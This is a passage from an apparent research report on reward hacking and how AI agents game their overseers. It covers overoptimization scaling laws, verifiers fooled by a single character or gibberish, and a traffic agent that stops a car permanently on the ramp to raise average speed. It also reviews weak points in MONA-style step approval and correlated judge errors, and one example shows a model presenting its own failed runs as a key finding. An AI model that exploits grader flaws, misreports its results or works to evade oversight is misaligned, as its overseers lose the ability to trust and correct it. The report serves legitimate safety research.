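Under reinforcement learning the condition is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta = 0$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

The agent loses its whole gain at twice the best distance in the first case and at about 2.7 times in the second. Beyond those distances, the formulas predict that it will be worse than the original agent.

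Larger reward models move the peak further out. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every size of reward model, while $\beta$ shrank as the reward model grew. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, reducing $\beta$ from 1/3 to 1/4 moves the peak from a distance of 7.4 to 20.1 and doubles the best possible gain from 2.5 to 5.0.

Agents with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimized against the same reward model, reached their peak true value at almost the same distance from their starting policies. The reward model also overestimated both by nearly the same amount. The larger agent gained less from training, but only because it was better to begin with. If the agent's strength or its lead over the reward model were decisive, the larger agent should have peaked sooner.

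They tested only those two sizes of agent, and warned that their models were not capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model. The formulas might not hold for an agent that could.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a reward model can support, given the number $M$ of human comparisons behind it. They assume that the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the agent knows nothing about the rest. If a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given request, the agent can do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ answers. The gain is therefore at most

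$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once the KL divergence exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit, and in practice it may exploit the reward model's errors. More comparisons raise the limit only slowly. With $p = 0.001$, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises it from 3.6 to 4.2 standard deviations. A curve of this shape closely fitted the results of experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

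This limit doesn't depend on the agent's ability, but only because Aouad and colleagues assume that the agent starts out not knowing which answers are good. A capable agent already knows a lot about that, and could use this knowledge to exceed the limit or to find where the reward model is wrong.

A larger overseer can also help when it is already larger than the agent. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), agents with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote stories, and judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters picked the better of two. The standard for true value was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which stories Reddit users had voted for. When the agent had 4 billion parameters and the judges answered without reasoning first, larger judges kept leading to better stories by this standard, even once the judges were larger than the agent.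 The pattern was less regular for judges that reasoned first.

Being more capable than the agent is therefore not enough to make an overseer safe from gaming. But the researchers did not train every agent against every judge, so their results can't show how much of the benefit came from the capability gap.

### Where the agent's strength did matter

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) provides the clearest evidence for the agent hypothesis. The researchers built nine flawed reward formulas for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained agents of very different sizes on each formula. With five of the formulas, more capable agents earned less true reward. With four of those five, the agents' behavior changed abruptly at a certain size.

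In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller agents let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Above a certain size, agents stopped the car on the ramp permanently, though nothing in the smaller agents' results had suggested they would. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but average journey time also rose because the stopped car never finished its journey.

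These tasks involve long sequences of actions, so some of the gaming may be multi-step. The rewards were also fixed formulas, which have no capability to compare with the agent's, so the experiment can't distinguish the agent hypothesis from the gap hypothesis. But it does show that a stronger agent can find a strategy that weaker agents never find. Pan and colleagues saw this even though most of the flawed rewards were positively correlated with the true reward, both early and late in training.

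Other researchers may have seen so little effect because they tested a narrower range of sizes. Pan's team varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task, while Gao's agents differed by a factor of five and Wang's by a factor of three. If an abrupt change were equally likely anywhere on a logarithmic scale covering a 10,000-fold range, two agents that differ by a factor of five would fall on opposite sides of it only 17% of the time, and two that differ by a factor of three only 12% of the time.

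### Which accuracy counts

The overseer hypothesis depends on how we measure accuracy. Wang's judges were ordinary models with no training as judges. Such training can make a judge more accurate on ordinary answers but also easier to exploit.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers, which compare an agent's final answer with an answer key. A program with fixed rules checked each answer first, and a language model rechecked any answer the program rejected. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to do this second check better. It then recognized 62% of the right answers that the program had rejected, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it approved were right.

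They then trained the same kind of agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, against both the original and the fine-tuned verifier. Training against the original verifier caused no trouble. Against the fine-tuned one, the agent's reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, and its true accuracy then fell steeply. The agent had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long gibberish.

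The original verifier could also be fooled. When Huang and colleagues wrote such tricks themselves, it approved 24% of answers consisting of an empty symbol, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned version. They suspect their agents were too weak to exploit it. If so, the agents' strength does matter, because it determines which of the overseer's flaws they can exploit. Lyu's results suggest another explanation, that the agents produced the tricks too rarely for training to reinforce them.

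Greater accuracy doesn't always make a verifier easier to trick. Another verifier with 3 billion parameters, which gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning, was more accurate than the fine-tuned one and approved almost none of the tricks. An agent trained against it kept improving, and the agent's reward stayed within 0.004 of the true score. Size doesn't guarantee resistance to tricks either. Of two Qwen models with 72 billion parameters, a general one approved 1.2% of the tricks and one specialized in mathematics approved 12%.

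Raychev and colleagues found a similar mismatch in creative writing. Judges that reasoned before choosing a story were more accurate on a fixed set of pairs than judges that answered at once, but they produced worse agents in seven of eight matched comparisons. Training a 4B reasoning judge raised its accuracy from 60% to 83%. The agent trained against the improved judge reached a peak rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the agent trained against the original judge was at 542. The two kinds of judge had different training methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. The 32B standard also answered without reasoning, so it could share quirks with the judges that answered at once.

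An overseer's accuracy also depends on the agent. All four judges tested on both of Wang's agents were less accurate on the larger agent's answers, even before training. The 1.5B Qwen judge's AUC was 0.74 on the small agent's answers and 0.68 on the large one's. The fixed rules in Huang's experiments likewise rejected correct answers more often when a stronger model had written them. So even if the overseer hypothesis is true, a fixed overseer could become easier to game as agents improve, because its accuracy on their answers would fall.

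### Why no single gap marks the limit

Wang's experiment and the Elo model both suggest that no single critical gap separates safe pairings from unsafe ones. In the experiment, the 1.5B Qwen judge was 1.76 ahead of the small agent, and the 7B judge was 1.49 ahead of the large one. A rule based on the gap alone would rate these pairings almost alike and slightly favor the first. But in the first pairing the fooled share reached 0.3 after 14 steps and ended at 0.98, while in the second it took 45 steps to reach 0.3 and ended at 0.41. In the Elo model, the same gap can be safe at one level of skill and unsafe at another.

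A developer would learn more from the overseer's true and false positive rates on the agent's current answers to each problem than from knowing the critical gap, because those rates directly determine whether approval still improves the agent. A critical gap could still exist for a particular kind of overseer, task and amount of training.

An experiment to settle how much the gap matters would need at least four or five agents, covering at least a hundredfold range of sizes, with each agent trained against every judge. The judges should come from several families, and some should solve far fewer problems than the agents. With that many agents, the gap and the judge's accuracy would no longer move together, so researchers could estimate $b_J$ and $b_A$ separately. The wide range of sizes would also make any abrupt change easier to detect.

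The experiment should also change a judge's accuracy without changing its ability, for instance by giving it the answer key to a random share of the problems. Each agent should train twice, once on problems shared by all the agents and once on problems chosen so that all agents start with equal accuracy. If strong agents were slow to game their judges in Wang's experiment only because they made fewer mistakes, they should game them sooner on the harder problems needed to equalize accuracy. Each agent would also need a matching run on true answers, to confirm that it could have improved. The researchers should record when gaming begins, both in training steps and in distance from the original agent, so that others can compare the results with Wang's and Gao's.

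## How far the evidence reaches towards superhuman agents

Even a larger crossed experiment would use agents whose answers people can check. A superhuman agent is better at its task than any available overseer, so predictions about it depend on arguments that today's experiments can only partly test.

The optimistic argument has four premises: one step is easier to judge than a long plan, developers can make steps smaller as agents grow stronger, a gamed step does limited harm, and overseers can improve along with agents.

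### The exchange under the MONA post

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo questioned whether this would work in a comment on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues. He imagined training a general computer-using agent on about a trillion small actions. For each action, two models would argue for and against it and a third would judge, together using about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). He asked whether the agent would simply learn to hack the judges by taking actions that look good to them but get nothing done.

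Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, gave an answer about a weak agent, which an ordinary human overseer could supervise without debate. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page a click opens, because this would expose many simple mistakes.

Caleb Biddulph, another of the paper's authors, considered agents at or slightly above human level. In Biddulph's version, a person chooses between two possible next steps while AI debaters point out flaws in each. The person marks down any step they can't follow, even a correct one. Biddulph thought it fairly safe to assume that such feedback stays useful while agents are not yet superhuman and their reasoning stays under a million tokens. Biddulph conceded that a sufficiently intelligent agent might confuse the rater so much that their feedback becomes unrelated to success at real tasks, though it was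 debatable when this would happen. Biddulph still preferred approval of single steps to approval of final results, because it is easier to win a person's approval dishonestly for the result of a weeks-long task than for one step.

Shah's reply covers agents weaker than their overseers, and Biddulph's defends approval on the grounds that judging outcomes would fail sooner. Neither claims that approval stays informative for strongly superhuman agents. Another reader pointed out that MONA is most interesting when the agent has better ideas than its overseer, since otherwise the overseer could choose the actions itself.

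### Judging a step means forecasting the rest

A single action may be harder to game than a long sequence, but its merit can still be hard to judge, because approval under MONA is a forecast of the action's later effects. An overseer who scores a plan for a bridge's foundations, for example, has to consider how the bridge will stand on them. The overseer therefore still faces part of the difficulty of judging a long plan.

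Richard Ngo made a similar point in the 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent works out the consequences of possible plans, whereas myopic training leaves that work to the overseer. Ngo also argued that myopic training doesn't prevent an agent from manipulating its overseer.

Another of Ngo's arguments is that anyone who could give perfect approval could also give perfect rewards to an ordinary agent. Write $A(s,a)$ for the approval of action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ for the state that follows. One reward that does this is

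$$r(s,a) = A(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_b A(s',b)\big]$$

The subtracted term cancels the value of everything that comes later. An ordinary agent that maximizes the sum of these rewards therefore values each action at exactly $A(s,a)$ and chooses the same actions as a myopic agent trained on approval. The conversion is practical only when there are few possible actions, because it requires an approval score for every action in the next state. But it shows that myopia doesn't change the best policy when the overseer is flawless, so any safety advantage must come from what happens when the overseer makes mistakes.

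The main reply to Ngo was that a small error in approval is less likely than a small error in reward to make a catastrophic plan the best one available. An ordinary agent searches over whole futures for high reward, so it can find a catastrophic plan that the reward overrates. With approval, the overseer would have to look at a catastrophic step and like it. In an example from that discussion, an agent that collects berries tries to take over the world to collect more of them, and its overseer sees this and disapproves. This protects us only if the overseer can recognize a step towards takeover, and a superhuman agent's first step might look like a routine purchase.

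### How small the steps would have to be

For strongly superhuman agents, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently short step may be "a strong constraint with uncertain size". Shorter steps also mean more judgements. If the agent offers a bad action at each of $n$ steps and the overseer wrongly approves it with probability $f$, independently each time, the chance of at least one wrong approval is

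$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If the overseer has an independent 1% chance of error on each step, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 63%. If the developer splits every step into ten, the error rate has to fall to 0.1% to keep the overall chance about the same. The rate may fall further if the overseer's errors come from having too much to read at once. But if the overseer can't see where the steps are leading, splitting them may not help much.

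Very short steps also make an agent slow to train and use. When Kokotajlo described actions as small as one click, Shah suggested combining about 100 of them into a step. Developers of a superhuman agent would instead have to make steps shorter. Their overseers would also need to understand a growing history before judging each step, so Biddulph wanted debaters to help them.

### When a gamed step does more harm

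If gaming mostly produces useless work, as the MONA researchers expect, developers can tolerate some of it. But even a small action can have a large effect. One line in a configuration file can open a company's network to outsiders. An agent might also use its single step to commit its future selves to a course of action, a possibility Farquhar and colleagues raise themselves. MONA doesn't reward this, but doesn't rule it out. To choose a safe step size, developers must know the worst thing the agent could do in one step, which is hard when the agent knows more than they do.

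Useless work can also be dangerous if people rely on it. The harm from a single report that wrongly declares the next AI system safe depends on what its readers do, so limiting the agent's own access to computers and money would not limit that harm.

### Overseers that stay ahead of the agent

The argument depends mostly on the last premise, because an overseer who kept up with the agent could deal with many of the problems above. In 2014, Paul Christiano, whose work MONA builds on, proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action their overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length.

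Christiano and others have looked for ways to keep the overseer more capable than the agent even when both are superhuman. For example, a person working with many copies of the previous agent might be able to judge the new agent's work, even though the team would be too slow to do that work itself. In debate, the judge and one debater together oversee the other debater. A developer who trains an agent to be more capable than its overseer has to hope that good behaviour carries over from actions the overseer understands to actions they don't, and myopic training does not obviously help with that.

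Greater capability may not be enough, however. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent that rewards a weaker one and asks when the weaker one will do its honest best. In this report's terms, let $I$ be everything the weaker agent knows. The rewards work if

$$\mathbb{E}[A(a)\mid I] = \mathbb{E}[V(a)\mid I] \quad\text{for every action } a$$

The agent may know that the overseer makes mistakes, but it must not be able to predict their direction. Otherwise it can pick an action that the overseer will overrate. Arbital calls this a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents, because the condition is hard to meet even when the overseer is smarter than the agent.

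Suppose an agent has to write an original story and copies one from an obscure book. The overseer may be a much better writer and still not recognize the copy, because they haven't read the book. The agent knows that the overseer will overrate the story. To prevent this, the overseer needs to be able to do the task and also know how the agent arrived at its action. This is one reason gaming can occur with no capability gap, as it did in Zhou's experiment.

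People usually get better at judging by seeing how things turn out, but MONA restricts this because approval must not depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by expected safety. In the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help with a plan that they could complete themselves, which limits the agent to such plans. In the second safest, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what follows.

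To go further, the overseer could rely on a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on how the action will turn out. But the overseer may not receive the information behind the prediction. In the loan task, traders might notice that the agent's summary hints at the applicant's nationality and correctly predict that the loan decision will score well. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning that the agent had cheated.

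Training the overseer on results has a similar weakness. A reader of the blog post suggested letting a weaker, trusted model make the decisions while a stronger model is rewarded for advice that the weaker one approves. One reply was that a weaker model trained to succeed at the task would learn to accept whatever the stronger one advised, and so would no longer constrain it.

### Overseers built from the agent itself

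Kokotajlo suggested using copies of the agent as judges and giving them longer to think, so that the overseer improves whenever the agent does. Biddulph thought this would probably make sense unless the copies colluded. But copies can also make the same mistakes without colluding.

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). A model that can't meet a standard may fail to recognize work that does. Some models also favor their own answers when they act as judges.

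A model that adds a fixed bonus when scoring its own work could be a good overseer. All the answers it compares during training come from the agent, so the bonus changes neither their ranking nor the covariance of approval and true value. The problem is greater if the model rates its own work higher because it can't detect the qualities that make other work better. If the agent produced something with those qualities, the overseer, as a copy of the agent, might mark it down.

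Some of what researchers have measured as self-preference seems to be poor judgment of this kind. A model that can't solve a problem is likely to misjudge answers to it, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by using other models of similar ability as a baseline. On mathematics problems, this lowered the measured self-preference of a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters from 54.1% to 20.0%, and five of the 11 models no longer favored themselves. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, most models still favored themselves.

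*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that only eight of 20 models favored their own answers, while nine marked theirs down and three showed no measurable bias either way. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own model's medical answers higher than other judges did. Without doctors' ratings for comparison, we can't tell how often those higher rankings were wrong.

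*Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025) reports that stronger models are better judges overall, but that their accuracy drops more than weaker models' does on questions they get wrong themselves. Those are the questions where it matters most that the overseer differs from the agent.

A developer could use judges from several companies instead, but their errors also overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine models were correlated. If each pair of $k$ judges has an error correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

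$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which by the same formula makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. More accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors, and judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Better ways of combining votes can reduce the harm from partly shared errors, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that a panel by itself can't expose an error that all its judges endorse.

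These correlations come from fixed sets of answers, but an agent trained against a panel has a reason to produce answers that all its judges get wrong, as Zhou's agent did with three judges. Copies of the agent with more time to think may well catch its careless mistakes, but are much less likely to catch mistakes that come from something neither the agent nor its copies understand.

### What the pessimistic argument needs

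The pessimistic argument also has several premises: that a superhuman agent can choose from a vast number of actions in a single step, that some of them exploit errors in human judgement that nobody has ever noticed, that the agent sometimes takes one of these actions, and that training then reinforces it.

The argument does not require heavy-tailed errors, because a trick only has to get more approval than the agent's honest work. As honest work nears full approval, a trick can gain less by comparison, which supports the optimists wherever an overseer can recognize good work. But an overseer may reject a superhuman agent's best work because they don't understand it, as Go experts might have rejected AlphaGo's move 37, and a trick then needs less approval to beat honest work.

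The argument does depend on how the agent finds the trick. In the simple model of training used earlier, the odds of a trick against honest work grow in proportion to $e^{t(A_{\text{trick}}-A_{\text{honest}})}$. If the odds start at $p_0$, the two become equally likely after

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/p_0)}{A_{\text{trick}}-A_{\text{honest}}}$$

In the model, a trick that starts with a probability of one in a trillion takes only four times as long to catch up as one that starts at one in a thousand. The model assumes that training responds to every possible action, but real training responds only to the actions the agent takes. In 1,000 steps of 256 answers each, the chance that the agent would take a one-in-a-trillion action even once is about one in four million.

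An agent can therefore easily make common errors by chance, but it hardly ever makes exotic ones that way. Lyu and colleagues had to plant tricks in their agent because it rarely produced them on its own. Zhou's agent didn't need exotic tricks, because ordinary arithmetic mistakes got past its judge. So for gaming based on familiar errors, the pessimistic argument doesn't depend on heavy tails or on an agent that aims at approval.

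An agent would probably have to search deliberately for errors that no human has met in order to exploit them. A superhuman agent could model its overseer, predict which arguments would work and try those first. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, an o3 model already acted on what it had read about its grader's preferences, although the researchers had supplied that information. An agent could also recognize a way to game its overseer and choose not to use it, in which case training would have no gaming to reinforce. Anthropic's recent models often mention graders but rarely cheat successfully in training, so awareness of a grader doesn't have to lead to gaming. However, we know this only because Anthropic could still check whether the models had cheated.

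Overseers can also refuse to approve what they don't understand. Christiano has described an AI that wants to build a particle accelerator to a particular design and justifies it with a physical argument that people can't follow. They can approve the design and hope it is sound, or reject it and permanently give up much of what their AI could do. If they consistently reject such proposals, the agent gains nothing from baffling them, though it can still gain from an explanation they only think they understand.

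Language-model overseers sometimes show this kind of caution. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyzed 4,551 judgements about whether work complied with rules. Detailed accounts of how an agent had done the work made some overseers confidently reject correct work, but did not make overseers miss errors. This counts against the view that explanations simply make overseers gullible. But these overseers could always see the evidence against a wrong answer, which a superhuman agent's overseer can't count on.

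### What separates the experiments from the target case

The experiments differ from the training of a superhuman agent in several ways, and these don't all bias the results in the same direction:

| | Most training experiments | A superhuman agent | Likely effect on the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Small language model | Better at the task than any overseer | Understate gaming, if stronger agents can predict more errors |
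| Overseer | Frozen model, often answering quickly | People and models who can investigate and change their standards | Overstate gaming |
| Approval | Verdict on a finished answer | Forecast of how useful an action will be | Understate gaming, if forecasts are harder to make |
| True value | Answer key or hidden tests | Often no standard better than the overseer | Gaming may go unnoticed in the target case |

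The best reason to think that the experiments exaggerate the problem is that their judges were frozen and hasty. Zhou's judge rejected almost all wrong answers once it had to write its own answer first. But a superhuman agent's overseer would often be unable to come up with their own answer.

The use of finished answers suggests the opposite. MONA's experiments and Heath's follow-up did use approval that took later steps into account, but the agents in them were no more capable than their overseers. Nobody has yet shown how reliable the overseer's forecasts remain in training when the agent understands the consequences of its actions better than the overseer does.

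Tasks with an answer key may also be unusual in how little expertise an overseer needs to judge them. In an earlier round of Epoch's tests, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch's staff recognized the mistake because they knew how to run such an experiment. An overseer who knew less might have taken it for a discovery, and would have had no answer key to check it against.

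### Measuring gaming without a better check

Researchers have no superhuman agents to study, so they use a weak model in place of the human overseer and a stronger model in place of the superhuman agent. They hold an answer key that neither model is given. Weak-to-strong generalization uses the same idea. The method works because the researchers have better information about the answers than either model. They would not have this advantage over an agent more capable than everyone involved.

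A check that is only slightly better than the overseer can give false reassurance. Let $G$ be the number of bad actions that the overseer approves, and $s$ the share of them that also fool the check. The measured amount of gaming is

$$(1-s)\,G$$

Suppose an overseer approves 100 bad actions and a check for gaming catches 90 of them. With a more capable agent, the overseer approves 200 and the check catches only 20. Measured gaming has fallen from 90 to 20, although actual gaming has doubled. Something like this happened to Liu, Yu and colleagues, who discovered only by reading the answers that their larger model was giving high marks to an agent that refused to do its tasks.

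A few correct answers can help calibrate a judge. However, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a result by Dorner and colleagues that a small amount of ground-truth data can't, in general, make up for the errors of a judge that is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

Developers could still, for example, plant actions with known flaws among the agent's own and count how many the overseer approves. They wouldn't need a better check than the overseer's, because whoever planted a flaw knows it is there. But the flaws would come from people or weaker models, and might be easier to spot than those a superhuman agent would find.

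Developers could also wait for results. Experts understood move 37 once the game was over, and a drug that seemed pointless may turn out to work. Developers can use such outcomes to audit an overseer without including them in the agent's reward. But if they replaced the overseer whenever the results disappointed them, outcomes would start to influence approval again, and MONA would lose some of its protection. Waiting also doesn't help when the damage is irreversible or the agent can fake the results.

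Finally, they could measure how approval declines as the gap widens among agents that people can still check, and extend the curve. Engels and colleagues did this with their ratings. Extending the curve assumes that no new kind of gaming appears beyond the last measurement, but one did appear in Pan's traffic task. Formal proofs avoid these problems, but only where people can state exactly what they want.

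### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game their grading.

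In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year at around 10%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called for AI companies to stop working on better algorithms immediately. According to Patel, Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

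These figures are one expert's judgement about takeover by any route, so they don't estimate how likely single-step gaming would be under MONA. In the experiments with judges that scored at once, larger judges delayed gaming but didn't prevent it, which fits Christiano's view of graders.

The first published replies to Paul Christiano's interview with Dwarkesh Patel were largely sympathetic. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, saw it as further reason to expect enormous changes within months, but noted that Christiano had stressed how uncertain the timing is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, went through the interview point by point and urged readers to listen to all of it.

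Christiano's remaining hope is that AI systems will work out how to control a superintelligence. People would then have to judge alignment research done by agents more capable than they are. Research that is easy to score offers some encouraging evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored the methods on public benchmarks. They contrast this with research that no benchmark can score, where flawed human judgement may let an automated researcher's errors through.
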